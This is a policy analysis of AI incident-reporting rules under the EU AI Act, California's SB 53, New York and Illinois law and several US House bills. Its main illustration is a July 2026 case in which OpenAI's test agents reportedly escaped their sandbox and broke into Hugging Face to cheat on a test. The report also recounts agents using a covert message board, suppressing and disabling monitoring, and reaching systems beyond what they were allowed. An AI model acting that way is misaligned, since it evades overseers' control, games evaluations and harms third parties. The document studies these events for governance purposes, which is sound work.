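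The AI Act requires a form of federation. Each country's market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful, receives reports about incidents on its territory and then has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If an incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality regulators. Under the Digital Omnibus, these bodies can obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority.

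This design makes sending reports to the centre mandatory rather than voluntary, which solves a problem that American patient safety organisations never solved. It is less clear what the centre does with the reports. In the draft guidance, the entry on the Commission's role is a single unfinished note: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". This is a serious gap, because an authority in Portugal needs to know about a failure in Finland in time to prevent another.

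The Digital Omnibus added a second reporting route, through the AI Office. The AI Office alone will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened. If such a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Spain and its provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but this rule does not require it to inform the Spanish one.

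Other laws divert many incidents away from AI authorities. When a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of injuries go to the medical device authorities instead. The draft guidance applies the same limit to some financial services and to AI that helps run water, gas, electricity and road traffic, because infrastructure operators already report disruptions under cybersecurity and resilience laws. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery too, but the Commission must write similar reporting rules into machinery law by August 2028.

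This is reasonable because a hospital device maker should not have to describe one injury to two regulators on two forms, and medical regulators understand injuries better. But Article 73 does not require those regulators to send their reports to the AI authorities. The Commission's collection could therefore be least complete on medical injuries and power cuts, which are among the harms that most concern the public. According to the draft, an explanation of how the different reporting laws fit together will come later.

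### Where the chain can break

A provider can report only what it knows, and the firm that makes an application often knows little about the model inside it. To address this, the amended Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and help it will give. Either party can be fined for breaking this rule, and developers of open general-purpose models are not exempt. However, the rule starts to apply only with the other postponed rules, and a small firm will have little power to negotiate with a large developer.

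Evidence can disappear in the meantime. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis. The draft guidance counts software updates and changes to log files among such alterations. But this rule does not bind the developer of the underlying model, which might replace the faulty version in a routine update before anyone tells it about the incident. A contract would have to require the developer to keep the old version.

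The developer cannot see how people use its model in other companies' products. The Code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the firms that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. A citizen's entry in the AI Incident Database could therefore lead to a legally required report, but only if the entry names the model or contains enough detail for the developer to recognise it.

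Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must also report serious incidents. A company that discovers one in its hiring software must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the company takes over the provider's reporting duties. The Act does not count people who use AI privately as deployers, so a patient using a health app has no such duty.

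### The chatbot case under the rules

The man was hospitalized for a bleeding stomach, so the harm meets the draft's standard for seriousness. He used the app for its intended purpose. Whether the firm would have to report the injury depends on what kind of product the app is.

A chatbot that offers the public general health information is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, in which case Article 73 does not apply. If the firm instead sells the app as a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor, the app will be high-risk from August 2028, but under the exception for medical devices the firm reports the injury under medical device law rather than Article 73. The host has no duty under either law merely for running the model.

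The developer must report serious harm to a person's health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, if the model is among the most capable and the developer has signed the Code. Suppose the man enters hospital on 5 March, his daughter complains to the firm, and the firm tells the developer on 2 April. The first report is due by 17 April and an update by 15 May. If the developer corrects the model on 10 June and treats the incident as resolved, the final report is due by 9 August, just over five months after the injury.

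But if the firm closes the complaint without passing it on, the 15-day period never starts. The Code binds the developer but not the firm, and in this case the firm has no duty to tell anyone. If the firm does pass the complaint on, the developer still needs the firm's logs to analyse the root cause properly.

A developer could file a complete and accurate report without mentioning the engineer or her warning, because the Code's reporting requirements cover outputs, inputs and failed safeguards. The AI Office might learn of the warning only if the engineer used the Office's separate channel for whistleblowers.

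### Near misses, secrecy and small firms

If the pharmacist had refused to sell the ibuprofen, no harm would have followed, so nobody would have had to report anything. The draft guidance justifies a high threshold as a way to spare authorities reports they do not need to act on. This argument has some merit when an authority has only seven days to take measures on each report.

The Code also gives near misses a limited role. A final report on a serious incident must include any related patterns, which can include figures on near misses. A near miss can also require a developer to revise its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, but only if the near miss materially undermines that explanation. The AI Office therefore learns of near misses mostly after a serious incident or when the developer has decided that they matter. To spot a weakness before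 anyone is hurt, an authority would need a separate, voluntary reporting channel like the one Wei and Heim recommend for learning.

Outsiders cannot learn much from the reports either, because neither Article 73 nor the Code requires anyone to publish them. The Code's public transparency rule covers only summaries of a developer's safety framework and its Model Reports. Confidentiality protects patients and prevents attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses, but neither is a reason to withhold totals. The Commission could publish the number of incidents by type of harm and cause without naming a company. Researchers could compare these figures with those from news-based databases. The totals would need care, because the Code lets a developer put several similar incidents into one report.

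Small firms complain instead that the Act is unclear. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes broad criticism from industry that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. A firm with ten employees may have to decide within days whether harm was "serious", whether its software caused it and which of several laws applies. The draft guidance helps with some of these questions, but parts of it are confusing. For instance, it treats damage to property as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose, then adds that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which would already be true of almost any unusable property.

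The burden is lighter than it first appears, because the Code's demanding schedule applies only to developers of the most capable models, and a provider under Article 73 can meet its deadline with an incomplete first report. The Digital Omnibus also simplifies technical documentation and quality management for small companies, but does not give them longer to report. That seems right, because an injury is no less serious when a small company's product causes it. It would help these companies more if their model suppliers answered their questions, and the written agreements could provide for this once the postponed rules take effect.

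## California's reporting law and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, and it requires their developers to report certain incidents to the state. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. State officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold.

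The threshold is high partly because a broader bill had failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, whose critics objected that it created new liability for harm caused by AI and forced developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as the result of a year's rethinking, with lighter regulation and requirements whose details companies can fill in as they establish good practice.

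SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The fine can reach $1 million per violation. In the chatbot case, the large AI company would probably be a frontier developer, but the firm that sells the health app would have no duty to report.

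### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
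- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

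Of California's definitions, only the clause on deception covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report the same theft.

SB 53 does not cover the case of the man with the bleeding stomach. He suffered a bodily injury, but a chatbot's wrong answer to a medical question is hardly a "loss of control", even though the law does not define that term.

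### Where the reports go

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after filing can amend its report.

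Members of the public can also file reports, so California has part of the hybrid system that Dixon and Frase proposed. The law requires the reporting form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not require a field for the model's name or version. The Office must review reports from developers but can ignore reports from the public. Few citizens could explain why an incident qualifies, so the public channel may be more useful to outside researchers or to a company whose systems a model has attacked.

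The law keeps the reports secret by exempting them from public-records requests. The Attorney General or the Office may choose to share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even these recipients may get redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). European rules on sharing are stricter, requiring national authorities to tell the Commission about every serious incident.

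From 2027 the Office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. The first could be very short, because few if any of 2026's best-known incidents appear to qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, says it is unclear what consequences a report to the Office will have.

### The break-in and how it became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them cheat on the test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed similar breakouts at about the same time.

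Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and said that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with such tests. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July and published a detailed account on 26 August.

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, the state might have learned of it from the news. Hugging Face's investigators traced the agents' activity to 9–13 July, so OpenAI could not have discovered it before 9 July. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on 24 July at the earliest, three days after OpenAI told the public.

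Other disclosures, including one by OpenAI, were much slower. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

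These delays support Branch's complaint in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), published soon after the break-in, that frontier developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own systems and announce it. But if an agent had reached a small business with no security team, the developer might have been the only party that knew.

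OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. As in California, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Fischer and Presta point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, and that the Commission guidance that extends it to cybersecurity breaches is not binding. Still, the notification gave European officials a reason to ask for more information, which California's reporting rules did not give the state's emergency office.

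### Applying SB 53 to the break-in

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury | No known injury, and no sign that the agents took a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human direction, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
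| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Agents communicated covertly and escaped the test environment | Arguable |

The break-in did too little damage to meet the first three tests. It is harder to rule out under the deception clause, which press accounts of SB 53 sometimes omit. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), for example, describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.

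It first requires deceptive techniques against the developer. An agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. But KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026), citing an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, reports that the agents used a covert message board to discuss ways to pass security tests. That looks more like an attempt to hide something from OpenAI, although a channel can escape notice without being designed to deceive.

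The clause also excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably does not apply, because the evaluation OpenAI's agents were in was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the company running the test.

The remaining requirement is to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that its agents wanted test answers and accessed five datasets, which is far from causing 50 deaths. A critic could reply that agents able to escape a secure environment and break into a company without instructions could do the same to a hospital or an electricity firm. The law does not explain how to measure such an increase in risk, and the developer makes the first judgement. OpenAI should have filed under a cautious reading of the law, but did not have to under the state's reading. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout so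 far had "clearly" met the bar, and the law's text supports little more than that conclusion.

A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the law's clause on deception. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions OpenAI's report in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were in ordinary use, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. But the ability to disable monitoring does not by itself meet the clause, which requires a model to have used deception.

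### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk.

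This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and because it includes conduct that "could" cause a breach, it would cover some near misses. But it covers only one kind of event. It would exclude an agent that took over OpenAI's own computers, because no third party would be involved, and a model that damaged another company's systems without touching confidential information. The emphasis on training and evaluation is also slightly misplaced, because the main obstacle in July was that nobody had been hurt. SB 53's form already includes a question about internal use, and none of the law's definitions requires a developer to have released the model.

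Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and argued that the governor should have accepted the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits, a means of emergency shutdown and clearer liability. Those measures might have made the break-in less likely, or given OpenAI a stronger reason to contain its agents, but they concern prevention more than reporting. In September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate an independently verified safety pact, which they said would not replace government action (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). A separate company-run exchange for incident information, SAFE, had been proposed within weeks of the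 break-in.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a way to bring "a range of loss-of-control incidents" into the reporting duty. The law's yearly review would not have covered this change, because it requires the Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

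On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks what they say. It recommends that California ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also counts the sorting of incoming incident reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

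The bargain in the Carnegie report depends heavily on reporting, because officials can check a company's account of an incident only if they know the incident happened. In July, the law left them relying on OpenAI and Hugging Face to announce the break-in.

The state's own recommendations followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out plans to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, Wiblin reports in *California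 has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on the allegations.

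The suit rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, forfeited profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The suit does not include a separate claim for failing to report under SB 53. A single failure to report a critical safety incident could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but only if the incident was reportable.

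According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during its investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that the reporting law had not brought out. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time he sued. The incidents were not all successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, but if the complaint is right, the public had heard of at most a third of them. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said OpenAI had failed to give detailed information about dozens of the incidents.

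An investigation is a poor substitute for routine reporting because officials need a reason to open one. Bonta announced his in September, after both Hugging Face and OpenAI had published accounts of the break-in.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It points to its published reports and its cooperation with the Attorney General. The complaint draws on some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including the one about agents disabling monitoring. McGregor says companies avoid keeping frank accounts of harm because they fear the accounts will become evidence, as happened here. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less, but Bonta also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little, which suggests that silence has risks too.

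Wei and Heim recommended that legislators decide in advance what liability can follow from an incident report. SB 53's reporting rules keep reports from the public but do not bar the state from using them against the company that files them. That may not matter much when an incident has killed someone, since a prosecutor would investigate anyway. It matters more for near misses, which the state will hear about only if companies look for them and describe them honestly.

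### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both give developers 72 hours to report and use essentially the same definition as California. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. They say the final version adopts California's term and its four kinds of incident. Illinois also requires outside safety audits.

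| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In effect | January 2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Definition | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Essentially the same |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Suppose that a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has deceived the company's monitoring in a way that meets the definition. If all three laws apply and the deadlines all run from discovery, reports would be due to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The developer has little to gain from waiting the extra 12 days, so it will probably report to all three states by the shortest deadline. If California adopts the proposed 48-hour deadline, its report will be due first, on 3 March.

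The common definition solves a problem found in most of the collections described so far. An event that counts as a critical safety incident in California should also count in New York and Illinois, so officials could add up or compare their cases without first reconciling different definitions. This common definition is the shared minimum in Dixon and Frase's idea of federation, although the states reached it by copying one another instead of following a single authority.

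There is no exchange of records. California's list of permitted recipients includes the federal government, but it includes other states only if "appropriate state agencies" covers agencies outside California. The law requires neither a shared incident number nor the model's name, so an official who received reports from all three states would have to compare the descriptions to see whether they concerned the same event. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a substantially equivalent or stricter federal rule, so that a company need not meet both, but it gives no such option for another state's rule.

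For now, the three laws would have a company report the same event to three states under the same definition. Extra reporting channels are useful when they catch different incidents, as they do for wildlife strikes on aircraft. But an incident outside the definition in California's SB 53 is also outside the definition in New York and Illinois, so those states' laws would not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in either.

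Having three sets of officials read the reports has some value, because the deception clause leaves plenty of room for judgement. Officials in New York might interpret it more broadly than officials in California, and a company would then have to report an incident in New York that it didn't have to report in California. The states could turn the duplicate reporting into a federated system fairly easily by accepting one common form with one incident number and agreeing to forward reports to each other under the same confidentiality.

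A federal process could make this easier or add a fourth filing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put a defence official in charge of designing a way to do it. Hoefer argues that such reports would help policymakers handle AI harms better by giving them a shared factual record. The states do not yet have such a record, and Congress could still override their laws.

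### Narrow and broad triggers

California's legislators had reasons for a narrow trigger. They wrote in SB 53's findings that the law should alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty means more work for those who report and for the authorities, particularly if officials must read each report by hand. A clear injury threshold is also fairer to companies that face large fines, because a developer knows whether somebody has died but may not recognise a near miss from an odd log entry. A central store of reports about unfixed weaknesses would also attract attackers.

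The Hugging Face break-in weakens this case. The law's stated purpose for reporting is to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and agents that escape a test and attack another company without instructions are an emerging risk by almost any standard. If reporting is required only after people have died, the state will usually be informed after the best opportunity to prevent those deaths has passed.

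GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, makes the fullest case for broad reporting triggers. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules specifying the data that developers must preserve, and follow-up to check that companies have fixed the problem and shared the lessons. It suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

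The difference between the proposals is clearer when they are applied to particular events.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic model in testing submits 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website | No | Probably not, since the government said its systems were never compromised | Probably |
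| An OpenAI agent allegedly escapes a training run and uses an outside chatbot | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Agents allegedly gain administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | Only if the deception clause applies | No | Probably |
| A health chatbot gives dangerous advice and a man bleeds | No | No | Depends on how lawmakers define harm |

The visa applications Hoefer describes were more embarrassing than dangerous. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic told the government about them. But a model that mistakes a live system for an exercise could do much more harm on a bank's website. A report like this is most useful before anyone is hurt, because other developers can check their own tests for the same fault.

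Worries about the number of reports seem exaggerated if only frontier developers file them. If OpenAI had reported every loss of control it described to Bonta, the Office of Emergency Services would have received just over 80 reports from one of the world's largest developers. NASA's aviation reporting system handles more than 10,000 a month. The number of AI reports would grow as companies run more agents, or if near misses were defined more loosely, but software and a short form could do much of the initial sorting.

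A broader trigger would still miss incidents that involve smaller models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier, and the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that such models may need further legislation. An agent built on a downloaded model may have no developer monitoring it, so reports would have to come from users, victims and security researchers.

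The arguments for narrow and broad triggers partly concern different duties. A $1 million fine and a 48-hour deadline suit events that are serious and easy to recognise. Near misses need a lower reporting threshold, more time and some protection for the company that admits to them. This is close to Wei and Heim's advice to separate reporting for accountability from reporting for learning. For accountability, California could keep its present definition and add the theft of weights and unauthorised intrusions into other people's systems. It could then set up a second, confidential channel for the rest. The July break-in would belong in the first group because OpenAI's agents had already entered Hugging Face's systems.

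## Reporting bills in the US Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced three bills in June and July 2026 that would create federal systems for reporting problems with AI models. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws. H.R. 9477 would require certain developers to report dangerous behaviour and capabilities within a week. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting much the same incidents as California's SB 53, but most would have to be reported even if nobody had been hurt. None of the bills was law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

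The table compares the rules in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) and two House bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | H.R. 9333 | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; the public may also report |
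| What | Flaws, with or without harm | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, theft of weights, some near misses | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, some deception of the developer, harm from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom | The standards institute NIST, or a research body it chooses | Commerce Department | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Deadline | None | 7 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
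| Who may read it | NIST and others would work this out | Commerce and agencies it shares with; congressional leaders learn of reports; exempt from public-records laws | Commerce staff who need to know, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Penalty | None | Up to $2 million, with each day a separate offence | Up to $1 million, with each day a separate violation |
| December 2026 | Through committee, not enacted | Introduced, not enacted | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |

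The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department, so all three bills would send reports to the same department. Each bill would still create its own collection with its own definition, and a developer could have to send Commerce two reports on one event if both mandatory bills passed. A draft of the annual defence bill would add a programme for Defense Department staff and contractors to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026).

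### Why the most widely supported bill is voluntary

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 by 35 votes to 0 in June. The bill would have NIST work with companies, researchers and agencies to agree on definitions and standards, and build a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. Companies have little to object to, because reporting would be voluntary and NIST could not punish anyone.

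The bill defines a flaw in nearly the same words as FLARE-AI, and states that a flaw does not depend on malicious intent or harm. An entry in the database would therefore not show that a product had injured anyone, so it would be less useful to a plaintiff than an account of an incident. The House Science Committee text is more cautious about incidents. NIST would only ask the same groups to define safety and security incidents, and to judge whether tracking them voluntarily would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

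McGregor explains this caution by comparing software with consumer goods. The Consumer Product Safety Commission collects and publishes data on dangerous products, but it struggled to gain that authority, which opponents still contest. No American regulator has done the same for software. Technology companies also have a recent reason to worry about records of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while the parties to about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

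This is why McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, which meet less resistance. He also wants them to label the data as covering security incidents, to avoid disputes with people who use "incident" to mean any harm. An agency could widen the collection once it had the staff and procedures to handle security reports.

H.R. 9333 departs somewhat from this advice by covering safety flaws as well as security flaws from the start. McGregor still welcomes it because he thinks its voluntary approach and its work on definitions would let NIST extend security practice to AI and leave room to cover other harms later. He also expects a difficult political fight over the terms and thresholds.

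A voluntary system is probably better suited to flaws than to incidents. Outside researchers who find flaws often want credit and a fix from the developer, while a company whose product has hurt someone has good reasons not to report it. New York's hospitals showed how few incidents a voluntary system may collect. H.R. 9333 is also the only one of the three bills with an obvious place for the pharmacist's report that a health chatbot gives dangerous advice about ibuprofen. Its database would not include the man's stomach bleed unless NIST later decided to track incidents.

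The Hugging Face break-in, which came a month after McGregor published his advice, was a security incident and so fits his starting point well. It also shows the limits of starting with voluntary reporting, because OpenAI could have said nothing to NIST about the break-in or about the other times it lost control of its agents.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model. The loss-of-control rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and probably many of OpenAI's other losses of control. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent that left its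 test environment for a few seconds before software shut it down.

The 72 hours would start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so the developer could not wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. It could amend the report later.

H.R. 9477 is broader and would cover:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
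- theft of model weights, and attempts with a credible chance of success
- capabilities that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up or automate AI research, if this could seriously affect national security or public safety
- near misses that something other than the developer's safeguards prevented

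The last item, the near-miss clause, resembles the AI Incident Database's rule for near harms but applies only to serious risks. Suppose a user asks a model for help with a biological weapon. If the developer's filter blocks a dangerous answer, the clause does not apply, because the safeguard worked. If the model gives the answer but the user lacks the skill to use it, the developer may have to report a near miss. The Commerce Department would then learn about failures that were harmless only by luck, which companies have the least reason to publicise.

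The items on capabilities are harder to fit into an incident system. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, as unprecedented. Under H.R. 9477, Anthropic would presumably have had to report these capabilities even if nobody had misused the model. Such a report could help a government prepare its defences, but a capability is not an event, and a total that combined capabilities with break-ins would be meaningless. The seven-day deadline is also harder to apply to a capability than to a theft, which a company can usually date, because researchers may come to recognise what a model can do over weeks of testing.

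H.R. 9477 excludes some behaviour that appears only in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI might have tried to use this exclusion in July, because it was testing its agents' ability to hack. It probably would have had to report anyway, since the break-in was evidence of a capability for cyberattacks, which the bill covers separately.

Neither mandatory-reporting bill would normally require a report about the man who took ibuprofen. H.R. 9477 would let Commerce add other reportable matters by regulation, but only if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety.

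### What officials could do with the reports

H.R. 9477 would require developers to report incidents and would protect those that comply. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or demand it in a lawsuit, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer. Officials could still act to prevent a risk to the public and could punish a company for failing to report. A victim could still sue over the incident using evidence from other sources.

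This is close to Wei and Heim's advice to decide in advance what liability attaches to a report. The protection also covers material that a company creates for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting a report. Existing server logs would remain available to a court, but it is less clear whether an internal investigation would be protected, because engineers would use it to fix the fault as well as to write the report. State courts have disagreed about the similar privilege for hospitals' safety reports.

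Commerce could enforce the reporting duty by demanding records, compelling witnesses to testify and investigating whether a developer had failed to report. It would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act offers much less of this protection. It requires Commerce to keep incident reports secure but does not bar anyone from using them against the developer. It exempts outside assessors' reports, but not incident reports, from public-records requests, though existing trade-secret exemptions might cover parts of the incident reports. State attorneys general who opt in could read the reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules. Because of these gaps, a cautious company lawyer would advise saying as little as possible in incident reports.

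The bill would allow a developer to report very little. Its list of required contents is nearly the same as SB 53's and, like that list, omits the model's name and version, although Commerce could add them by regulation. H.R. 9477 would have developers report the causes and failed safeguards they know of, but it does not list the model's name or version either. Neither bill requires an incident number that other databases could use.

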